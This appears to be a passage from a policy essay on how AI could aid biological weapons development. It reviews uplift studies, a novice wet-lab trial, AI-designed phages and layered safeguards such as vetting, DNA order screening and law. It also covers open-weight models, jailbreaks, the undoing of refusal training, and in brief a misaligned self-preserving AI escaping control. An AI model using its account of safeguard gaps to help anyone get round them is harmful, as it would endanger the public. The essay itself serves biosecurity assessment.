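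Design tools have since become much more capable. When Sandbrink wrote, they could design proteins with simple, single functions, and he thought they might eventually design whole organisms. Three years later, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) reported complete viral genomes written by AI. The models learn from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and not people, and the team used a natural phage as a template. Brian Hie, who led the research, told Science News that no AI had produced an entire genome before (*AI generated its first working genome*).

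According to a summary by CAS, a scientific information service, the team had nearly 300 designs made as physical DNA, and 16 of them yielded working viruses. A mixture of the new phages killed bacteria that had evolved resistance to the natural template, which a comparable mixture of natural phages could not do. This is good news for treating resistant infections, but it is also evidence for Sandbrink's view of the ceiling, since a design tool helped a skilled team make phages that outperformed natural ones in one respect.

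Designing a working phage is still far from making a weapon. Phage genomes are tiny, and the team had a natural template and a well-equipped laboratory, yet it had to build hundreds of designs to find a few that worked. CAS notes that as genomes get longer, the number of designs a team must build and screen grows far faster than the cost of computing. Better design tools therefore move the difficulty from the data stage of the chain to the laboratory stages, where a group needs money, staff and facilities.

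### What language models know and what beginners can do with them

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test with 57 expert virologists. Its 322 multiple-choice questions cover practical laboratory problems and were written to be hard to answer with a search engine. Many include images, and many come from problems the virologists had faced themselves. Specialists answering questions in their own fields averaged about 22%. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored roughly 95% of them, members of the team reported in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). By May 2026, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of leading virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

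The AI Frontiers commentary argues that the chance of a deliberate release grows by orders of magnitude, because only a few hundred people have come out of the top virology programmes but hundreds of millions use language models. This assumes that expertise passes more or less intact from the model to its users. The test measures the model alone, and it leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a newer model, therefore treats the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

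In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, either with access to several leading models or with only the internet. Ten participants without a technical background answered written questions, alternating between the two conditions. The other 47, who had programming experience, each typically did one long coding task in one condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

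The models helped a lot, raising accuracy from about 5% to just over 17% after statistical adjustment. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two percentages is closer to 3.5. On the virology test, beginners scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them. Experts scored 22.2%, but they had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison favors the beginners.

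In the one long virology task, the group with models did no better than the group without them (53.4% against 58.2%). Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. If they are right, much of the uplift elsewhere came from help with finding and sorting information.

They also report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered misuse. Participants not mentioning a problem is weak evidence for this, particularly since much of the material was ordinary biology questions that a safeguard should let through.

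### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question in a real laboratory. Their nonprofit, Active Site, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus.

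The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did so. The difference is far too small to show that the models helped or hindered.

The group with models did better on most of the smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, more people in the group with models got that far. Using one statistical model to pool all five tasks, the researchers estimated that access to AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest hindrance to a large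 benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

The trial also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, so it didn't test whether they could set one up themselves. They did the steps as separate exercises, some of them simplified, and never had to combine them into one project or hide what they were doing.

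### Why high scores did not carry over to the laboratory

A test question isolates one problem, but a laboratory procedure fails if any step fails. Someone who gets each step right 80% of the time and can't retry will complete a ten-step procedure only about 11% of the time. Participants in the trial could retry as often as they liked, but each failure used up some of their eight weeks.

Physical skill is part of the explanation too. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

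Beginners are also bad at getting help from an expert system. Virologists wrote the test questions in their own vocabulary and included the relevant facts, but a beginner at the bench doesn't know which facts are relevant. Even in the computer study, the models working alone often scored higher than beginners using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong, and heavier users did no better than light ones. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who has recorded oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, points out that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad.

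Some of the advice was bad. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks with a colleague. They examined a step in the DNA task that required only reasoning, in which participants had to choose the right components from a supplied set. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with models as choosing correctly. Twelve of the 56 finished the task, so poor manual skill seemed to have stopped the rest.

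The notebooks showed that many of the 56 ordered the right components along with several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right components and a method that could work. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% success rate among all 56. Nobody knows whether the others would have failed later anyway, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, but poor advice clearly explains some of what had looked like a lack of manual skill.

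Confident errors by today's models protect society a little, because they waste the time of people who can't recognise them. If Scientist AI made honest predictions with well-calibrated probabilities, it would make fewer such errors and would show a beginner which suggestions were doubtful. The honesty and calibration that are supposed to make it safe from misalignment would also make it more useful to a poisoner, unless the Guardrail stopped the answer.

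### What a null result from 2025 can show about 2026

The trial does not establish that the models it tested were useless. Far fewer people finished than planned, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Before the results came out, subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would finish with the internet alone and 27% with models. The data do not exclude that ratio of 2.25, but the success rate with models was far below the prediction. At 27%, about 21 people in that group would have finished, and only four did.

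The trial showed that this work is harder for beginners than experts had believed, with or without AI. That finding should last, because the internet-only group's results do not depend on which models were available. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, makes this point for METR (2026). He writes that researchers used to disagree about what beginners could do unaided, and that they now have a baseline for judging any larger effect a later trial finds. He also warns that such trials may understate how much a model can help a user who has had more time to learn to use it.

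The finding about the quality of advice is already out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and that newer models cope better with badly written questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift, which seems likely. Nobody knows how much more, because a user who gets past one step with better advice then faces the next obstacle. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026.

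Other evidence from 2026 suggests that the newest models still have serious weaknesses in practical science. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them which experiment to run next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but seldom picked the right next one, though a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge. A beginner would lack the expertise to supply that hint. OpenAI has built its own benchmark from raw laboratory data, explaining in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that tests built on published figures may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

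Experts may be a more important group to watch than beginners. Anthropic found that its Mythos and Opus models helped scientists with doctorates work much faster and write better protocols for complex virology experiments than colleagues who had only the internet. Every protocol still contained an error that would have made it fail. This study covered only written work, and the large laboratory trial tested only beginners. Righetti wants researchers to start designing trials with experts now. These trials are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed way to score success at something new.

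Greater success in the laboratory also does not necessarily raise the danger by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the trial in which models made beginners five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. One would expect this smaller increase if much of the risk comes from people whom such help would not affect, or if most beginners would still fail at other stages.

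### The case for scepticism

At the end of 2024, Peppin and colleagues set out in detail why they doubted that AI helps would-be attackers much. Few people had tested whether language models help, and the studies with a proper comparison, one with 45 participants and another with 100, found no statistically significant advantage over the internet alone. A third study, which had alarmed many readers, had no internet-only group to compare with. Their main argument was that getting information is only an early step, and an attacker still needs materials, equipment and training. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. They also thought that design tools were too brittle to add much danger.

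Parts of this are out of date. The early studies used models of the GPT-4 generation, and Zhang and colleagues have since found that newer models give a large advantage over the internet on computer tasks. The phage genomes make it hard to keep calling design tools brittle. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would seriously help beginners, which is weaker evidence than finding that the models do.

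The argument about the chain has held up much better, and the laboratory trial strengthened it. No public study has shown that AI helps anyone make a real pathogen, produce it in quantity or deliver it. Joe Torres, another of the trial's senior authors, thinks the results should reduce worries about people with no scientific background.

Sceptics can also point to how rare biological attacks are, though this is much more reassuring about design tools than about language models. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Expertise plainly doesn't make people want to carry out such attacks. The most capable users of design tools are mostly trained scientists, so this evidence applies to them. The fear about language models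 is that they will give ability to people who already have the motive, and we can't judge those people by how biologists behave.

The lack of evidence about the later stages is hard to interpret. Researchers who made parts of a biological weapon to measure uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. A Microsoft team designed altered versions of dangerous genetic sequences to test the screening of DNA orders, but never made any of them to see whether they worked, after being warned that others might mistake this for weapons development. Studies with harmless substitutes can show that a particular obstacle has become smaller, but not that the obstacles together would still stop someone from making a weapon.

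## Whether access rules and law can govern misuse

Technical difficulty is only part of what stands between a would-be weapon maker and an attack. Other people are in the way too: the company that runs the AI system, the supplier that sells the DNA, and the police. Some people conclude from this that misuse is the easier of the two risks to manage. Their argument has four premises:

1. Misuse needs a person who intends harm.
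2. Other people can identify that person, deter them or punish them.
3. Governments already control dangerous knowledge this way, and attacks have been rare.
4. Nobody can deter or punish a misaligned AI system that is more capable than its overseers.

If misuse is more tractable for these reasons, a design that removes misalignment but leaves the risk of misuse unchanged seems worthwhile. However, some of the premises are much better supported than others.

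### Intent, deterrence and the historical record

Misuse by definition involves a person, who has to buy equipment or recruit helpers, and this gives others a chance to notice. That remains true with science-only AI as long as it only answers questions. But malicious people can be behind misalignment too. Bengio and colleagues point out that some operators might deliberately release a self-preserving AI system because they think the profit or the damage is worth the risk, or because they want AI to replace humanity. Rules that restrain such people therefore reduce the risks of both misuse and misalignment.

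Deterrence works better on some attackers than on others. In August, RAND (2026), an American policy research institute, published a strategy for preventing biological attacks that use AI. In RAND's podcast interview with lead author Steph Guerra, *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the host notes that the strategy focuses on disasters at least ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic. Guerra's team sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from an individual with few resources to a state with AI and biology close to America's. The team found a trade-off, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). Ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. A state programme is hard to block, but a government may decide against an attack if it expects others to trace it.

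Punishment can also come late. Aum Shinrikyo carried out a chemical attack in Matsumoto nine months before it attacked the Tokyo subway, and the police did not stop the cult in between. Japan executed the cult's leader in 2018. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. He died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the credentials a vetting scheme would look for.

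Biological attacks have been rare, but it's not clear that governments deserve the credit. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that terrorists and apocalyptic groups have repeatedly attempted such attacks, with limited success because the weapons are so complex to build and use. If that difficulty is the main reason attacks have been rare, we can infer little from their rarity about how well the rules will work once AI makes the weapons easier to build and use.

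Governments have also controlled materials much more than knowledge. The basic physics of nuclear weapons has been public for decades, while the fuel is scarce and closely guarded. Biology has no close equivalent of that fuel, because living things copy themselves and companies sell made-to-order DNA. Controlling biological knowledge is therefore newer and less tested than the argument suggests.

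### Vetting users and monitoring what they ask

An operator can reserve a system's most dangerous abilities for people whose identity and work it has checked. This should be easier for science-only AI than for a general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Most customers of a science-only system would be laboratories whose staff are already overseen by employers, funders and safety committees, so the operator could refuse everyone else without losing much business.

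Some developers already restrict access in this way. Anthropic withholds protein design and some other research biology from the generally available version of its most capable model, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

Vetting works best against a lone beginner with no institution behind him. An organised group might recruit a scientist who passes the checks. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, recruited a trained virologist. A state can employ its own scientists and may have its own models. Vetting also can't stop anyone from using a model whose weights are public.

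Monitoring is meant to catch some of the people who pass the initial check. The operator looks through requests for signs of dangerous work, then warns the user, closes the account or tells the authorities. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* reports that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their country while asking for help with making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. The disclosure shows that some users give false information about themselves and that a company can sometimes find out, but not how many such users the company missed or what the users in these cases meant to do.

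A single request is often ambiguous, and each company sees only its own customers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which reprints RAND's main findings, explains that signals from AI developers, DNA sellers and equipment suppliers may form a recognisable pattern only when combined. Combining them would require a central body that no single company or government can provide. Its records would also raise privacy questions, since nearly everyone in them would be innocent.

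Most of these safeguards are still voluntary in late 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says all its member firms have published frameworks committing them to safeguards against large-scale misuse. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including AI help with biological weapons, but it largely lets them choose their safeguards.

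The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include help with such weapons. However, the Act exempts systems that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Some developers of science-only AI might claim that exemption, although lawmakers presumably did not have AI with superhuman ability in chemistry in mind. Narrow design tools may also fall outside the rules on general-purpose models.

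Britain has no equivalent law. In a July progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), UK ministers said they would look at options for legislation, including on the dual-use risks of AI in biology, "as soon as parliamentary time allows".

Companies may also be preparing for too narrow a set of attackers. A commentary in TIME argues that AI developers concentrate on the scenario of a lone terrorist making a virus and pay much less attention to all others. If so, their best-developed safeguards target the attacker whom access rules were already most likely to stop.

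### A guardrail that estimates harm

Scientist AI's Guardrail could add a check on each individual answer. In cases of misuse, its estimate of harm has to include what the user will do. Let $h$ be the harm, $a$ the answer, and $c$ everything the system knows about the user and the request. If $t$ ranges over types of user, such as a pharmacologist or a poisoner, then roughly

$$P(h \mid a, c) = \sum_t P(t \mid c) \times P(h \mid t, a).$$

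The Guardrail compares this with the chance of harm if it withholds the answer. $P(t \mid c)$ is entirely about people. $P(h \mid t, a)$ depends on both chemistry, such as how toxic the compound is, and what a person of type $t$ would do with it.

A STEM AI can judge a request by only part of the chemistry involved, so it could filter by content but not by user. Its developers could have it withhold every toxicity score above some level, but then pharmacologists would lose those scores too.

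Even with a good model of people, an AI would struggle to identify dangerous users because they are so rare. Suppose that one in 100,000 people who ask a certain question wants to hurt someone, and that the details of a particular request are 100 times as likely to come from such a person as from anyone else. The chance that this user is dangerous is still only about 1 in 1,000. Refusing such requests would mean turning away about a thousand harmless people for every dangerous one. That may be justified if the harm is a pandemic, but it would be hard to defend for most ordinary toxicology questions.

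Vetting makes the problem easier. If the operator knows that a request comes from a hospital's cancer laboratory, it can give the Guardrail this information, which improves $P(t \mid c)$, so the Guardrail needs to refuse fewer legitimate users. But vetting also makes an insider look safer than he is.

Scientist AI has no memory between queries, which protects against misalignment but also makes it harder to detect misuse, since misuse may become apparent only over many requests. Ordinary software could log each user's questions and give the log to the Guardrail as context. If the log also included the system's answers, it would restore some of the memory that the designers removed. A log of questions alone seems safer, though users' later questions would still depend on the earlier answers.

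Nobody has built a Scientist AI capable enough to test any of this on real misuse. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra says that models kept on a company's own servers are not tamper-proof either, and that planners should assume people will find ways around any single measure. Her advice is about present safeguards, but it probably applies to the Guardrail too.

### Screening DNA orders and restricting data

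A genetic sequence is of little use to someone who can't turn it into physical DNA. Many laboratories buy their DNA, so the seller can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check whether the customer has a plausible reason for wanting it. Such screening should stop many individuals who depend on commercial suppliers. It would do less against a group using a respectable company as a front, and very little against a state that makes its own DNA.

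Unlike vetting, order screening also gives some protection against misalignment. A seller can refuse a dangerous order whether a person or an AI agent placed it, so screening lowers both $U$ and $A$ if a misaligned agent might try to make a pathogen.

CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* calls current list-based screening uneven and recommends a standard system that uses AI. List-based screening looks for sequences that resemble known ones, but design tools can propose a sequence that has the same function as a known one without closely resembling it. ScholarPeer notes that researchers demonstrated this gap in existing screening software and then patched it. That is encouraging, but screening will have to keep improving as design tools do.

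The law on screening is patchy. Britain has only guidance, and the July report said that ministers would decide within a year whether to give it legal force. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework asked government-funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but the White House ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace it. The European Commission proposed binding rules in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025, which Parliament and the member states must agree to before they take effect. A seller in a country without rules can weaken all of these measures. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* therefore argues for mandatory screening under the same rules across jurisdictions, along with checks on customers.

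Restricting data would act earlier, by limiting what a system can learn in training. Developers could leave the most dangerous findings about pathogens out of a model's training data, and the institutions that hold such data could release them only to approved scientists. Guerra told Axios that she favours this kind of tiered access. She is less worried about drug companies, whose data are mostly proprietary, than about openly available tools and data, including those from universities.

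Restricting access to hazardous data suits science-only AI because the developers already choose what the system learns. A system for designing materials or proving theorems could do without virology. Restrictions would hinder a system for developing vaccines much more, since findings that help explain how a virus spreads are useful to both vaccine developers and attackers. Restrictions would also come too late for data that people have already copied, and a state could produce its own data.

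Guerra says that most biological data are now free and open, because biologists work to make discoveries and save lives. Britain has issued guidance to the holders of major genomic datasets and plans to review whether to make it law. Controls on dangerous biological data are therefore still mostly an aspiration.

### Criminal law, treaties and the problem of states

Criminal law is the most complete of these layers. Britain has banned developing and possessing biological weapons since 1974, and the United States has had a criminal statute since 1990. A 2017 EU directive requires the member states it covers to criminalize developing such weapons for terrorist purposes. These laws let the police act long before anyone releases a weapon, if they find evidence of intent. But asking an AI system about a toxin is usually legal and proves little by itself.

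The threat of prison should deter someone who wants money or revenge and expects to live with the consequences, but it will not deter someone who plans to die in the attack or believes the world is ending. Courts also can't do much for the victims of a weapon that has already spread across continents. The value of criminal law therefore depends heavily on whether the weaker layers, monitoring and order screening, alert the police early.

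States are a different problem because they write the criminal law. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids them to develop such weapons, but no inspectorate checks that they comply. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a weapons programme that CNAS calls "shockingly large". According to the Hoover Institution, an accidental release from a secret Soviet facility killed 66 people in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the truth came out officially only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

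The treaty's record is poor evidence that society already knows how to handle this problem. The treaty may still have done some good, since most countries have joined and it gives governments a shared standard for condemning violations. CNAS also offers a more practical explanation for why states rarely use biological weapons, which is that the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. If design tools made them easier to control, that reason for restraint would weaken.

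According to the UK government, countries negotiating to strengthen the treaty have provisionally agreed on most proposals but still disagree about some, and the next review conference is in 2027. Britain has also told the treaty's members that Russia broke the ban by poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a toxin, a conclusion it reached with Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands from samples taken from his body. Investigators can evidently attribute an attack even to a powerful state, though that did not prevent the killing.

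Political support is also uncertain. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes the convention as poorly suited to challenges that arose after it was written. CGSR, a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, says that American leadership on biosecurity can no longer be taken for granted and that White House interest has risen and fallen through six administrations (CGSR, 2026). RAND warns that several of its own measures would lose their effect if the United States acted alone.

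No rule can reliably keep a capable state from the knowledge it wants, so much of RAND's strategy is meant to make an attack less attractive. A government may hesitate if it expects others to detect an outbreak quickly, identify who caused it and limit the damage with vaccines. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab would support this approach. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reprints the government's plan for the lab, an independent non-profit that would begin by using AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

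The government is providing £100 million for the lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to another £200 million, mostly in credits for using their models. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the same package includes £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The lab might reduce the damage from misuse, but its initial task does not include vetting users or screening DNA orders, so it leaves the gaps in access rules open.

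### How much the layers might reduce the risk together

RAND combines nine measures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one extends screening to more materials and customers. Three are meant to deter attackers through early warning, attribution and fast response. The last two monitor AI use and share warning signs.

The case for layers is partly arithmetic. Suppose an attacker has to get past four safeguards. If each independently stops 70% of lone beginners, the share who get past all four is

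$$0.3^4 \approx 0.008,$$

or less than 1%. If each stops only 10% of state programmes, about 66% get through. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same set of rules could be excellent against one kind of attacker and nearly useless against another.

The assumption that these safeguards are independent is also optimistic. A scientist's good reputation could get them through the AI company's vetting, the DNA seller's customer check and the rules on data access. Safeguards would work better together if they relied on different evidence. For example, once a person's identity has been checked, checking what they order would add more than checking their identity again.

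The best-known attempt to estimate the combined effect relies on expert judgement. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists who had done well in forecasting tournaments. The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, then revised their estimates for various hypothetical AI capabilities and safeguards.

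The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. In a separate scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus, the estimate was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% with safeguards. People can easily misread these figures as a fall from 1.5% to 0.4%, but those two estimates come from different scenarios.

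The safeguards in that scenario are demanding. Governments require the most advanced models to remain proprietary, developers protect them against jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions), and major economies make DNA sellers screen both orders and customers. The experts estimated that these safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of added risk, or almost nine-tenths. If the risks stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 12% without the safeguards and 4% with them.

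These figures support the claim that misuse is tractable only if the experts' judgment can be trusted. The experts assumed that governments and companies had put the safeguards in place, and nobody tested whether the safeguards worked. Their record on AI was also poor. Most participants expected models to match top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. That does not mean the true risk jumped to 1.5%, because a forecaster who imagines AI matching top virologists early may also be imagining faster progress in general.

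In the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, however, most participants slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak after they saw how few beginners had succeeded in the laboratory trial. One study can evidently shift expert opinion on such rare events, so the direction of the safeguards' effect is more trustworthy than its size.

Experts outside that survey are hopeful too. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that many of the specialists it consulted thought risk could be meaningfully reduced now, and that they agreed on the value of layered defences. But none of the jurisdictions described here has the full set of measures. ScholarPeer reports that the hardest parts of RAND's strategy would take more than four years to build, which matters a great deal if science-only AI becomes capable sooner.

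### Whether misuse is easier to govern than misalignment

Nobody can deter a misaligned AI system that has already escaped control, but before that happens the law can reach the people and companies developing it. A regulator can inspect a developer, fine it or forbid a release. Only a few companies can train the most capable systems, and governments know where to find them, whereas potential misusers number in the millions and may be anonymous. If tractability depended only on finding the responsible people, misalignment would look like the easier problem.

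Law is better suited to preventing misuse than misalignment. A poisoner knows what he intends, so a credible threat of punishment can deter him. A developer may sincerely but wrongly believe that its system is safe, and the prospect of a fine doesn't give its engineers a way to find a hidden goal. Law can force them to look for one, or to stop until they know how, but somebody still has to solve the technical problem. Preventing misuse requires fewer new discoveries. Governments already know how to require DNA sellers to screen their orders, and most of the remaining work is political and administrative.

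Access rules work best against isolated beginners, but STEM AI and narrow design tools would give most of their uplift to people who already have expertise. Some of these experts work in respectable laboratories, and others work for states. The argument that their misuse can be governed has to rely on deterrence and detection, which have a much less reassuring historical record.

These doubts don't justify building an unrestricted agent with the same scientific knowledge. DNA screening and criminal law would apply to users of either system, so they reduce both $U$ and $U'$ and leave the comparison between them mostly unchanged. Vetting may even favour the science-only system, because limiting access to known laboratories costs a developer less for a scientific tool than for a general assistant. That advantage lasts only while the developer controls who can run the system.

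## What openly released model weights do to access rules

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers, so the developer can no longer vet users or monitor their questions. If somebody later discovers that the model is dangerous, the developer can't delete the copies people have downloaded. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't solve the problem, because people who have the weights can usually undo that training.

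Some other safeguards still work after a model's weights are released. A DNA seller can screen an order no matter what software the customer used, and developing a biological weapon remains a crime. But the release removes the controls that act earliest, so the later ones have to catch everyone who tries to misuse the model.

Publishing the weights would weaken Scientist AI's protection against misuse more than STEM AI's. Scientist AI's Guardrail is separate from its Predictor, so anyone with the Predictor's weights could run it without the Guardrail. STEM AI is restricted because its weights contain little information about people, and every copy would have the same restriction until someone trained it on more. Limits on a model's knowledge survive publication better than rules about its use, which is why some researchers also want to keep knowledge of dangerous biology out of open models.

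### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single index of general capability. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier version of the comparison found a three-month lag.

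The laboratory trial described earlier gave beginners the leading models of mid-2025. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models at that time, scores 147.3 on the index. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with open weights in April 2026, scores 151.6. So anyone can now download a model with at least the general ability of the ones in the trial. The trial's null result is therefore mildly reassuring about the open models of early 2026, but we can infer little from it about later ones.

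The index doesn't measure biology, however, and the lag varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, compared results on public and private tests and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied in full to Epoch's figure for the index, the lag would be closer to eight months.

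In biology, the gap could be much larger or even reversed. It widens when a developer removes hazardous biology from a model before publishing it. It could reverse because closed models refuse many dangerous requests, so a weaker open model might give a would-be poisoner more help than a stronger closed one. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025) reports that Chinese models, many of which are open, complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Those figures are a year old and don't measure how useful the answers would have been to someone making a weapon.

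### How open the biological tools are

Specialised biological tools are a separate case because most of their developers never had access rules. The most detailed survey of their risks, the Global Risk Index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced (Zakaria 2026, *Global Risk Index*). RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that the index put 13 of the 57 in its highest category of concern and another 15 in a middle category that called for case-by-case review. Eight of the 13 were fully open source.

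That percentage is based on only 13 tools. The team rated each tool on its availability as well as its capabilities, so open tools were more likely to be placed in the highest category. The survey therefore doesn't show that dangerous tools are more open than harmless ones, but it was already too late to withdraw eight of the tools that most concerned the team.

Few biological AI models have safeguards. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov examined more than 360 models for Epoch AI in 2025 and found safeguards such as filtered training data, refusals and access controls on fewer than 3%. Epoch AI's newer *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. It found documented safeguards on 3.2% of them, and on 1.4% when large general-purpose language models were excluded.

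These figures are low partly because most biological models don't need safeguards. Even among the 57 advanced tools in the Global Risk Index, the team thought about half needed no immediate action. Villalobos and Atanasov also found that the most capable models tended to have more protection. A better statistic would be the share of high-concern tools that have effective safeguards, but Epoch AI did not assess whether any safeguards work.

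Vetting and monitoring depend on an interface that the developer controls, but only 3.8% of the models in the newer count are available solely through one. About 23% of all the models have open weights, while 58% come with the code needed to run them and 46% with their training data. A competent group could sometimes use the code and data to train its own version of a model whose weights it couldn't download.

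### Cheap copies and knowledge that is already public

Low training costs suggest that science-only AI would be harder to contain than a frontier agent. Biological models whose developers report their computing power took anywhere from roughly one day on a single graphics chip to several million dollars' worth of computing to train. Even the largest of these training runs used about a hundredth of the computing power needed to train a frontier general-purpose model. About one in five of the models Epoch AI counted is adapted from an existing model, which usually costs even less than training a new one.

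Universities produce most of these tools, and governments would find it much harder to watch thousands of research groups than the few companies that can train a frontier agent. Zakaria points out that export controls on advanced chips often don't affect biological tools, because their developers don't need many chips. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* raises a similar problem with laws that apply only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The computing power used to train a chatbot is a good guide to its capability, but nobody knows how far that holds for biological tools.

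The opposing argument is that much of the knowledge in a science-only AI may already be public. The uplift it gives a person depends on what else they could use, which now includes open models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that both scientific novices and experts can cause biological harm without any AI. If an open general-purpose model already offers the same chemistry and biology, a science-only system adds little danger, even if it is widely copied.

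A simple calculation shows what this argument depends on. Let $P_{\text{open}}$ be an attempt's chance of success with the best tools that anyone can already download, and let $P_{\text{new}}$ be its chance once a new science-only system is available too. If people make $N$ attempts a year and other open models take $L$ years to catch up, the new system adds about

$$N \times L \times (P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{open}})$$

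successful attacks. Suppose there are ten attempts a year and the system raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. If other open models catch up in four months, it adds about 0.003 attacks. If they take ten years, it adds 0.1, which is thirty times as many. These inputs are invented, but the ratio would be the same for any $N$ and any fixed difference in the chance of success.

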